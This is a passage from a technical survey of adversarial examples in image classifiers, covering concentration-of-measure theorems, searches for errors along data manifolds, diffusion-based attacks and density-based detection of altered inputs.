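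In *Distance Learner*, Chetan and Kwatra (2022) train a network to predict how far an input is from each class's manifold, instead of predicting a class label. To create training examples, they estimate the directions of the manifold around each data point from its nearest neighbours, then move the point off the manifold by a known distance. The network chooses the class with the smallest predicted distance, and it can reject inputs that are far from both manifolds.

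They also made the spheres more like image data by placing 50-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space, so that hundreds of directions lead off the data instead of one. The radii stayed at 1 and 1.3. They chose 50 dimensions because Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the dimension of common image collections was below that. An ordinary classifier again made no errors on random test points but was still easy to attack. The distance learner was much more robust, about as robust as a network trained on adversarial examples.

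However, their attacks could leave the spheres, and in this version nearly every direction leads off them. The experiment therefore shows that training a network on the space around the data protects it from attacks there, but not whether errors on the spheres themselves remain when the data occupy so few of the available dimensions.

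## Does high-dimensional geometry force errors close to real images?

Theorem 5.1 shows that most points on the inner sphere lie close to an error unless the classifier is almost perfect, but the proof assumes the data are spread evenly over a sphere. If a similar theorem held for photographs, small perturbations could fool every imperfect image classifier, whatever its design. Researchers proved several broader theorems in 2018, and later work tested whether image data meet their assumptions.

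### The concentration function

Take any set A that contains at least half of the data distribution's probability, and enlarge it by adding every input within a distance b of it. Call the enlarged set A_b. The *concentration function* α(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside:

α(b) = the largest possible value of 1 − μ(A_b), over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2.

Concentration of measure means α(b) is tiny even when b is small. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of the data lie within b of an error.

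The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the data lie farther than b from every error. The set of all points within b of that half leaves out a probability of at most α(b), which is less than the error rate, so the set must contain an error. That error is within b of some point in the half, which contradicts the assumption.

Spheres, Gaussian noise and uniform noise in a cube all have concentration functions that fall very quickly. So do inputs with independent coordinates, if distance is the number of coordinates changed. For example, if all 150,528 values of an ImageNet-sized image were independent and a classifier had a 1% error rate, changing about 1,180 values (0.8%) would be enough to cause an error on at least 99% of images. However, images with independent pixels look like static, and the 2018 paper left open whether real images are concentrated.

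### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a function g turns d independent standard normal numbers into an image. This is how many image generators work. They also assume that g is smooth. In the simplest case, moving its input by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If a classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length η or less is at least

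1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, the ratio of the perturbation's length to the image's is about 2L/√d. With L = 1, that is 2% for d = 10,000 but about 30% for d = 43, the top of Pope and colleagues' range for ImageNet. The theorem therefore guarantees small perturbations only if images vary in far more ways than those estimates suggest.

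The altered image in this theorem is an output of g, so it lies in the support. But the theorem uses the prediction-change definition, under which the new label may be correct. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorem would also apply to people, because it holds for any way of sorting the images into classes. If human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a large d.

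They also prove that a classifier in this setting can avoid being weak outside the support. It can replace each input with the nearest output of g and label that output. Any perturbation that changes its prediction is then at least half as long as the shortest one that does so while staying within the support.

### Bounded density on the cube

With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a unit cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider a class whose density is never higher than U, and a classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to that class. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or can be fooled by a perturbation of length ε or less is at least

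1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(Their statement of the theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is about 99.3%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly across them changes each value by 1/388, or about 0.7 of a level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Nobody could see a change that small.

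The theorem doesn't assume that the classifier makes errors on unaltered images, so it also applies to perfect classifiers. If two classes each fill half of the cube, U is 2 and the bound is still 98.6%. A perfect classifier's boundary is then the true border between the classes, and nearly every image is within a distance of 1 of it. Crossing that border changes an image's true class, so the theorem describes small-perturbation adversarial examples only if the true classes are more than ε apart.

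The strength of the bound depends on U. Suppose a class fills only a smaller cube with sides of 0.9. Its density, U, is then 0.9⁻ⁿ, or about 10⁶⁸⁸⁸ for these images. The bound rises above zero only once πε² is about as large as the logarithm of U, which requires a typical change of about 47 levels per value. Adding more pixels does not reduce that change, because U grows exponentially with the dimension.

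Shafahi and colleagues give an example where increasing the dimension doesn't change the limit on robustness. They enlarge MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. The change per pixel needed to fool the best possible classifier stays the same, much as it did for Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier. Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling. This suggests that the added vulnerability came from ordinary training rather than the geometry.

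Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 classes are more spread out, with a lower maximum density (U). They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

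### How far from the data could errors be?

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a theorem like theirs could hold for MNIST. They looked for a set that contains 1% of the digits but is as far as possible from the rest. Since the best choice on a sphere is a cap, they made a flat cut through the data, perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, with 1% of the training images beyond it. The average distance from a test image to this set was 6.59.

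| Error set on MNIST | Share of images in it | Average distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cut, direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Flat cut, a direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary trained network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

(Attacks can miss the nearest error, so the last two distances are probably too high, especially for the adversarially trained network.)

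So no theorem can show, from a 1% error rate alone, that a classifier's errors on MNIST must be closer than 6.59 on average to the digits. The ordinary network's errors were five times closer than that, whereas those of the networks on the spheres were near their limit.

The difference comes from how the data vary. Unlike a sphere, MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, and an error set placed far out along one of those directions is far from most digits. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved this for Gaussian data. If an error set has probability μ, then the share of the data within a Euclidean distance ε of it is at least

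Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation in the widest direction. The number of dimensions matters only through σ.

The cut through MNIST only concerns average distance, and nobody has turned it into a classifier. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (*Empirically Measuring Concentration*, 2019) instead estimated the share of images that a bounded attack must be able to push into an error. They drew boxes around dense clusters of training images, treated everything outside the boxes as errors, and counted how many test images came within reach of that set. Prescott and colleagues later replaced the boxes with flat cuts. Any set found by either search can only lower the estimate of the share that geometry makes vulnerable.

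| Data and largest change per value | Share in the error set | Share within reach, boxes | Share within reach, flat cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| Gaussian noise in 784 dimensions, 1 standard deviation | 5–6% | 89.8% | 26.4% |

The last row tests the methods, since the right answer for Gaussian noise is known to be 26.0%. The flat cuts came very close to that figure, and the boxes were far off.

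Real networks do much worse than these limits. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a 12.7% error rate misclassified 53% of images under attack, compared with 29% for a box-based set of similar size. On MNIST, the figures were 10.7% and 8.3%. The flat cuts later showed that the MNIST network had seemed close to its limit only because the box search was poor.

The estimates also cover errors off the data manifold, because the error sets extend through the whole input space. They rule out concentration of measure as the main reason networks fail on these datasets, but they don't show that anyone can train such a robust classifier. Prescott and colleagues note that building one from an error set requires knowing the correct label everywhere outside that set, and that the classifier may not be learnable.

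### Localised distributions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer involves *localised* distributions. (They call them "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues changed the name to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.) For data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, a class is localised if all but a share δ of its probability lies in a region with a volume of at most

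C · exp(−εn).

Here n is the dimension, ε is the length of the perturbations and C is a constant.

For a classifier to err on at most a share δ of the data under perturbations of length ε, at least one class must be localised, meaning that most of its points lie in a tiny part of the space. The points of a class that are safe from attack lie inside the region that the classifier assigns to it, at least ε from the edge. In high dimensions, removing even a thin layer from the edge of a region removes almost all of its volume, so the safe points occupy only a tiny part of the space. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

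Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since all the classes could occupy the same tiny region. Adding separation between classes is sufficient. If at most a share γ of each class's images fall within 2ε of another class's region, some classifier errs on at most δ + γ of the data under attack. This classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, except where these expanded regions overlap.

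Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere. One class lies within an angle of 0.1 radians of a fixed point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for spheres gives no information here because the density is unbounded. A flat cut between the classes is still robust. The angles of the first class from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so a perturbation of 0.01 radians can change the label of only 10% of its points, whatever the dimension. In high dimensions, almost all points of the other class are far from the cut, near the equator that has P as its pole.

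The proof shows only that a robust classifier exists and provides no general way to learn one.

### The same pictures at several resolutions

Comparing MNIST with ImageNet can't isolate the effect of dimension, because the pictures differ in content too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore took three other datasets and shrank each picture to different sizes. The datasets contained 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images to be classified by which of ten generators made them.

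They first measured localisation. For each class, they found the perpendicular directions along which its images vary (the principal components) and drew the smallest box along those directions that contained every image. From its volume they calculated

λ = −ln(volume) / n,

so the volume is exp(−λn) and the typical side of the box is exp(−λ). If λ stays constant as the resolution rises, the volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

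λ rose with image resolution. For the seeds, the average went from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the typical side of the box fell from 0.45 to 0.05. Each class's box also shrank relative to a box around the whole collection.

The method needs more images than dimensions, but each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand images. The researchers therefore created at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals. That barely exceeds the 27,648 dimensions of a 96 by 96 image, and with so few samples a box comes out too thin in its narrowest directions. For independent Gaussian samples, this bias would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32, much less than the measured rise. But altered copies of the same photographs aren't independent, so the bias could be larger.

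Even the lowest average, 0.80, is enough to make Shafahi and colleagues' bound uninformative. The bound would become informative only if pixels typically changed by about half their full range, but real attacks need to change them by at most a few levels out of 255.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four resolutions and four kinds of training or defence on each collection. They measured the smallest perturbation that fooled each network on each image. The last two columns of the table give the typical change per value (on a scale of 0 to 255) that was enough to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of images.

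| Collection | Average λ, 32 pixels | Average λ, 96 pixels | Change needed, 64 pixels | Change needed, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated images | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The perturbations' total length still grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, because they cover 39 times as many values. But the images' length grew about sixfold, so the perturbations shrank relative to the images.

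If images filled the cube evenly, a perturbation of the same total length would work at every resolution, so the average squared change per value would fall 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. If the larger images were just enlarged copies of the smaller ones, the limit for the best possible classifier would not fall at all. The measured falls were between these two cases, at about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and 23-fold for AI-generated images.

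Having more network inputs can't be the whole cause. One of the four designs uses CLIP, which first resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. The squared change that the undefended version of this design withstood on food photographs still fell 6.5-fold.

One prediction from geometry mostly held. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved, again for classes of bounded density, that in high dimensions, forcing a particular wrong label takes a change hardly larger than forcing any wrong label. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the average ratio of the first change squared to the second squared fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for food, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for AI-generated images. Since the classes don't meet the theorem's assumption, even the falling ratios are weak support for the prediction.

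The experiment therefore confirms that higher resolution makes these networks easier to fool, but the usual geometric argument does not explain why. The theorems derive vulnerability from probability spread widely through input space. As resolution increased, the classes took up a smaller part of that space, so the theorems guaranteed less vulnerability, yet attacks became easier. Something else must account for the trend, such as the growing number of directions that lead off the data or the way networks are trained.

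Geometry could still contribute to errors near real images if the classes are localised but lie very close together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't measure how far apart the classes are, because they consider measuring this generally intractable for real images. Errors can also occur on ordinary-looking images even though these theorems fail, and searches along learned manifolds have found some.

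## Have adversarial examples been found among ordinary-looking images?

To find out whether errors lie among ordinary images, researchers need a way to change an image while keeping it on the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) did this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using a dataset whose manifold they had built themselves and approximate manifolds for three collections of real images.

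### Changing the settings instead of the pixels

The artificial dataset, called FONTS, shows the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, at 28 by 28 pixels. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts, which are set by six numbers within fixed ranges. Because the program is differentiable, a search for errors can calculate how a small change to any of these numbers affects a classifier's output, and adjust the six numbers instead of the 784 pixels. As long as the numbers stay within their ranges, the result is an image that the program could have produced for the dataset.

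The real collections were EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces). For each class in these collections, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator that turns a code of ten numbers into an image. The search started from the code of a test image and could change each number by up to 0.3.

It found errors on all four datasets, though these errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes made visual sense, for example removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary attacks added what looked like random noise.

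The images that cause these errors are ordinary for the generator, whose codes are meant to follow a standard normal distribution. Changing all ten numbers in a typical code by 0.3 lowers its log-density by at most about 3 nats, and the log-densities of random codes have a standard deviation of about 2 nats. Whether the images are also ordinary compared with the real data depends on how good the generator is.

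### Where ordinary attacks end up

Stutz and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, and measured how far the results were from the manifold. On FONTS, they searched for the closest image that the program could produce with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. This means the attack moved the images at nearly a right angle to the manifold. They got the same result on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold with a flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

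Their explanation is that a well-trained network has a low loss everywhere on the manifold near a test image. If the loss hardly changes along the manifold, it must rise fastest in a direction that points away from the manifold, and attacks follow that direction.

But a random perturbation would give almost the same measurements. It would typically move an image off the manifold by more than 99% of the perturbation's length on FONTS and about 97% on EMNIST. The results therefore don't show that networks are especially weak off the manifold, and neither does the autoencoder test of Shamir and colleagues.

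### One kind of error follows test accuracy

In their more informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. With more data, test error fell and the on-manifold search succeeded less often. The relationship between the two was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator's images were less like real test errors.

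Ordinary attacks succeeded about equally often regardless of the network's test error. Their success rate stayed close to 100% against fully connected networks, and the pattern also held for other network designs and a different attack. Success depended on test error only for adversarially trained networks.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. An on-manifold error is an image that could appear in a test set, so it's a test error found by searching. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' result on the spheres, where errors could be far from the data only if they were extremely rare.

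The two kinds of error also have different remedies. Training on the on-manifold errors improved test accuracy on FONTS, especially with few training images, but had no effect on robustness to ordinary attacks. Ordinary adversarial training improved that robustness, but the networks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy on unaltered images.

### Do attacks transfer better if they stay near the data?

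If ordinary attacks mostly find errors off the manifold, those errors might be specific to one network. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that the decision boundaries of different networks tend to agree near natural images and diverge farther away. An attack that drifts off the manifold would then fool the network it was made for but not others.

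Researchers modified existing attacks by adding a step meant to pull the image back towards the manifold and using a better starting point. Across 16 combinations of attacks made on one ImageNet network, the average success rate against 12 other networks rose from 22.5% to 39.3%.

However, the default "manifold" step only resizes the image. For the simplest attack, adding this step alone raised the average from 15.2% to 20.2%, about as much as the better starting point did. Resizing removes fine detail, which could improve transfer even if the manifold played no role. Using an image generator instead of resizing added another four or five percentage points in some cases. This is somewhat better evidence for the manifold explanation, since a generator is trained to model natural images.

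### Rare in the training set or rare in reality

"Low density" can refer to the training set or to the distribution it came from. An image can be far from every training image and still be typical of the distribution. On the 500-dimensional spheres, for example, every point is typical, but random points are all far from one another.

Adding training data shrinks these gaps very slowly. On a manifold of dimension d, halving the typical distance to the nearest training image takes about 2ᵈ times as many images. Pope and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 26, so halving the distance would take about 8,000 to 67 million times as many images.

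Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, call gaps in the training data "blind spots". They suspected that adversarial training protects only images close to the training images. To test this, they measured the average distance from each test image to its five nearest training images, using a network's internal features instead of pixels. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks on adversarially trained networks tended to succeed more often on test images that were farther from the training data. These starting images were unaltered test images, so they came from the same distribution as the training images, and were isolated because the training sample happened to include few images near them.

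Zhang and colleagues then made blind spots deliberately by reducing the contrast of test images and sometimes brightening them. The table shows the results for an adversarially trained MNIST network. In the last column, the limit on the attack is reduced in proportion to the contrast.

| Change to the digits | Accuracy before attack | Attack success, usual limit | Attack success, stricter limit |
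|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Contrast reduced to 90% | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| Contrast reduced to 70% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| Contrast reduced to 70%, then brightened | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Both the network and people could still read the altered digits correctly, but the network had lost almost all its robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, reducing the contrast to 90% and brightening the images raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 56% under the stricter limit.

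Zhang and colleagues say the altered digits still belong to the true data distribution because people recognise them easily. This is true if the distribution includes all legible digits. But MNIST digits have black backgrounds, and in the last row of the table the background is grey, at 30% of full brightness. The process that produced MNIST would almost never produce such an image, so its density is low in the distribution MNIST was drawn from as well as in the training set.

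The grey background also suggests a simpler explanation for the failure. During adversarial training, a black pixel could rise to at most 30% brightness. When the background starts at 30%, even the stricter attack can raise it to 51%, a background brightness that never occurred in training.

The distances don't support the blind-spot explanation here either. Reducing the contrast to 70% barely changed the digits' distance from the training images, yet attack success rose about tenfold. Either the feature distance doesn't capture the relevant change, or something other than distance from the training data caused the increase.

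The network classifies the blind-spot images correctly. The errors are small perturbations of those images, and the attack doesn't constrain the perturbations to stay on the manifold. The experiment shows that robustness can fail on valid images outside the training set's range, but it doesn't show that errors occur at high density.

### Drawing errors with diffusion models

Later work searches for natural-looking errors with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, treat an adversarial example as a sample from a product of two distributions:

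p_adv(x) ∝ p_victim(x) · p_concept(x)

The first factor is large for images that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class, and the second is large for images of a particular thing, such as one corgi in many poses and places. Earlier work centred the second factor on a single photograph. Centring it on a whole concept covers more images, so the two factors should overlap more.

A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose p_victim is a normal distribution centred at 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and p_concept is a normal distribution centred at 0. If p_concept also has a standard deviation of 1, the product of the two densities peaks at 3. That is three standard deviations from p_concept's centre, where p_concept's density is about 1/90 of its maximum. If p_concept instead has a standard deviation of 3, the product peaks at 5.4, which is only 1.8 standard deviations from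 p_concept's centre, and p_concept's density there is about a fifth of its maximum.

The method was tested on 26 objects and 30 wrong classes, with the best of ten samples kept each time. It made an ImageNet network choose the intended wrong class in 97.8% of cases, compared with 59.2% for the version centred on one photograph. In a user study, its images scored 0.97 for similarity, compared with 0.80 for the single-photograph version.

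Those figures are for the successful images with the lowest confidence in the wrong class. Selecting those with the highest confidence lowered the similarity score to 0.88 and improved transfer, but the intended class was still among other networks' top five predictions at most 11.5% of the time. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that errors near the manifold are widely shared. However, Liu and colleagues mainly measured errors of any kind, which are easier to cause than a particular wrong classification.

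The formula doesn't guarantee that the samples have high density. When the two factors barely overlap, the product is concentrated in the tails of both, as in the first version of the example. Also, p_concept is a model trained partly on images made by another generator. An image can be likely under that model and still be unlike anything a camera would produce.

### People can usually tell

Human ratings are a partial check on whether adversarial images look ordinary. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person saw 50 ImageNet photographs and 50 images made by one of six attacks. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models. One of the diffusion attacks, AdvPP, is the single-photograph method that Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues extended.

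| Attack | Method | Share of attempts that fooled the network | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

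Fazlija and colleagues set the threshold for practical equivalence at a difference of 0.2 points. Even for AdvPP, which rarely fooled the network, the difference was 1.1 points.

The ratings may overstate how noticeable the changes would be in attacks on an ordinary classifier, because this network had undergone adversarial training and fooling it probably took larger changes. The raters also knew to look for modifications. Still, misclassified images that people readily identify as altered are unlikely to have a density similar to that of ordinary photographs.

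Automated measures of realism ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order from people's ratings. Natural Color Fool, which people rated lowest, scored best overall, including on a standard measure of how closely the features of a set of images match those of real ones. A good score on such measures is therefore weak evidence that an image is typical of the real data. Likelihoods from learned density models also have problems.

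### Has the true class changed?

Moving along the manifold can turn one class into another, because a continuous change can make a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an altered image x̃ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original class y is still the most probable one:

p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

These probabilities refer to the true distribution, which is unknown for real images. Training a separate generator for each class makes the condition more likely to hold, since a generator trained only on 5s should mostly produce 5s. But it doesn't guarantee the condition, because a badly formed 5 may look more like a 6.

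Stutz and colleagues also tried a single generator for all classes, changing each number in the code by at most 0.1. Some images still changed class. Training on the errors from this generator slightly reduced test accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST, whereas training on errors from the class-specific generators had improved it. That improvement would be hard to explain if most of the class-specific errors had also changed class, because they would then have been wrongly labelled training data.

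Attacks with diffusion models often rely on a weaker check of the true label. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) takes the true label to be the class the generator was given. At each generation step, the method also nudges the image towards being classified differently by the attacked network. The reported success rate against a standard ImageNet network is 97.6%, but the nudging could sometimes produce an image that really shows the other class, which the network would then have classified correctly.

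*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) avoids this uncertainty by using artificial images with a known true boundary between the classes. For a standard network, the images with adversarial errors were about as far from the true boundary as images in general, so ambiguous images can't explain most of these errors. For a network trained with random pixel noise, the distances were similar to those of ordinary test errors, which makes its adversarial errors almost as excusable as ordinary ones.

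Errors inside a training distribution have been found for letters and simple shapes, and *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) reports that they are widespread for images of objects. It also reports that robust training did not remove them, as we would expect if robust training mainly corrects errors off the manifold. The evidence is weaker for natural photographs, because researchers have to rely on a generator to estimate the density and often to supply the label as well.

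## Detecting attacks by refusing low-density inputs

Standard attacks mostly move images into regions of low density, whereas finding errors among ordinary-looking images takes special search methods. A system might therefore stop most attacks by refusing to label low-density inputs. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) made this seem more plausible by reporting that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than the original data, and that a statistical test could flag sets of 10 to 100 inputs that contained them. Using a density threshold is more ambitious because it requires a separate decision about each input.

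### How a density threshold works

Setting up and using a threshold takes four steps:

1. Fit a density model p(x) to unaltered training images.
2. Compute −log p(x) for clean images. The lower an image's density, the higher this number.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the cut-off δ so that 5% of the clean images exceed it.
4. Reject a new input if −log p(x) is greater than δ, and classify it otherwise.

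How well the threshold works depends on how far attacks lower the density compared with the normal variation between images. In the earlier Gaussian example with 3,000 thin directions, the log-densities of ordinary points had a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The threshold would detect a perturbation that lowers the log-density by 50 nats about 37% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 16% at a 1% rate. It would always detect a drop of 15,000 nats.

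Detection rates also depend on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the detector from attackers who have full access to it and try to evade it. Any defence should easily pass a test against unaware attackers, so passing it is weak evidence of security.

### One model that classifies and rejects

The MNIST result that puzzled Gal and Smith comes from Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, which first appeared in 2018. Their *deep Bayes* classifier is a generative classifier, meaning that it models what images of each class look like and predicts the class with Bayes' rule:

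p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x | y) p(y) over all classes.

The density p(x) is therefore a by-product of classification. Perhaps the best-known classifier of this kind, naive Bayes, treats the pixels as independent once the class is known, which suits images badly. Deep Bayes instead assumes that each image comes from a hidden code z, a list of 64 numbers for MNIST and 128 for colour images. In one version, the class and the code together determine the image:

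p(x, z, y) = p(y) p(z | y) p(x | z, y).

In a "bottleneck" version, the image depends on the code alone:

p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y | z) p(x | z).

Computing p(x, y) exactly would mean integrating over every possible code. Li and colleagues approximate it with a second network, q, which proposes codes that could have produced x if its class were y. With K proposed codes z₁, …, z_K,

log p(x, y) ≈ log [ (1/K) Σ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ | x, y) ].

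Dividing by q corrects for the network proposing some codes more often than others. The classifier does this with ten codes per class and predicts the class F(x) with the highest log p(x, y).

The same numbers supply three tests for rejecting an input:

- The *marginal test* is a plain density threshold. It rejects x if −log p(x) > δ.
- The *logit test* uses the joint density of the input and its predicted label. It rejects x if −log p(x, F(x)) > δ_F(x), with a separate cut-off for each class. If someone alters a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", log p(x, dog) should be unusually low.
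- The *divergence test* compares the predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_C with their averages p̄₁, …, p̄_C over training images of the predicted class. It rejects x if Σ p̄ⱼ log(p̄ⱼ / pⱼ), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is too large. This mainly catches unsure predictions and doesn't need a density model.

Each cut-off is the average value on clean training images plus α standard deviations. Li and colleagues chose α so that each test rejected 5% of those images.

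### What the tests caught

In the main experiments, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector. The table gives results for PGD, a standard multi-step attack, against four versions of deep Bayes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column is the share of images misclassified times the share of those errors that the marginal test missed.

| Images | Largest change per value | Classified correctly | Errors caught by marginal test | Wrong and not caught |
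|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 80–87% | 34–58% | 7–10% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 27–57% | 50–88% | 9–21% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 6–33% | 84–98% | 2–11% |
| Airplanes and frogs | 0.05 | 67–84% | 6–13% | 14–30% |
| Airplanes and frogs | 0.1 | 22–67% | 8–14% | 28–72% |
| Airplanes and frogs | 0.2 | 4–53% | 33–43% | 27–65% |

On MNIST, the test caught most errors once the change reached 0.3, which is large enough to see easily. Medium-sized changes got past the combined system most often because they were large enough to fool the classifier but often too small for the test to catch.

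The results were much worse on the second task, which used only the airplane and frog images from CIFAR-10. At a change of 0.05, the marginal test caught barely more than 5% of the errors, the rate at which it was set to reject clean images. Even at 0.1, where the distortion is visible, it missed at least 86% of them. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's squared error in each pixel is a poor way to score natural images. The classifiers did better than the detector, though at 0.1 none of the discriminative models they tested classified more than 1% of the images correctly.

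Li and colleagues used two classes because the models were poor at distinguishing all ten, and two of the versions classified fewer than 50% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. To handle ten classes, they gave the models the internal features of a VGG network instead of pixels, which raised accuracy to between 88% and 93%. In the bottleneck version with features from a middle layer, the marginal test caught 99% of errors at a change of 0.1 but only 19% at 0.01, where 31% of images were misclassified and not caught. Unusual predictions were a more reliable sign of these smaller attacks than low density. The divergence test caught 90% of the errors at 0.01, and 94% on the plain VGG network, which has no density model.

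The same was true of the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. At the setting that worked best against both the classifier and the density tests, the marginal test caught 11% to 21% of errors, while the divergence test caught at least 90%. Many of the altered digits were ambiguous even to a person, such as a 4 that looked like a 9. These images may be near the true boundary between two classes as well as the classifier's boundary.

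### A reply to the spheres

The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres have normal density, so a separate density model would not detect them. Li and colleagues argue that using one model for both classification and density estimation avoids this problem. If an input passes the logit test, p(x, F(x)) is high, so the input is close to the manifold of its predicted class. Unless the input is ambiguous, that is also its true class. If it is ambiguous, the divergence test should reject it, so every error should fail at least one test.

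The argument assumes that the model's density is accurate. The model would accept an outer point as an inner one only if it put substantial inner-class density on part of the outer sphere. With a shared model, every undetected error on unambiguous data is therefore a mistake about density, but such mistakes can still happen. Gilmer and colleagues' networks were almost perfect on random points and still wrong in rare places, and a density model that fits typical data well can fail in the same way. Their theorem about the distance to the nearest error also holds for any classifier, including generative ones.

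Refusing low-density inputs could still help if a model assigns low density to the points it misclassifies, even when their true density is normal. The detector could then reject those points without refusing many ordinary inputs, because random data rarely land on them.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. On MNIST with a change of 0.2, an attack that didn't account for the detector reduced the bottleneck version's accuracy to 57%, and the logit test caught 66% of the errors. A detector-aware attack that put more weight on evasion reduced accuracy only to 71%, but the test caught just 22% of the errors. They concluded that an attacker could not defeat the classifier and the detector together, since evading one made it harder to fool the other. But the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected,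 which is what matters for security, rose from 14% to 22%.

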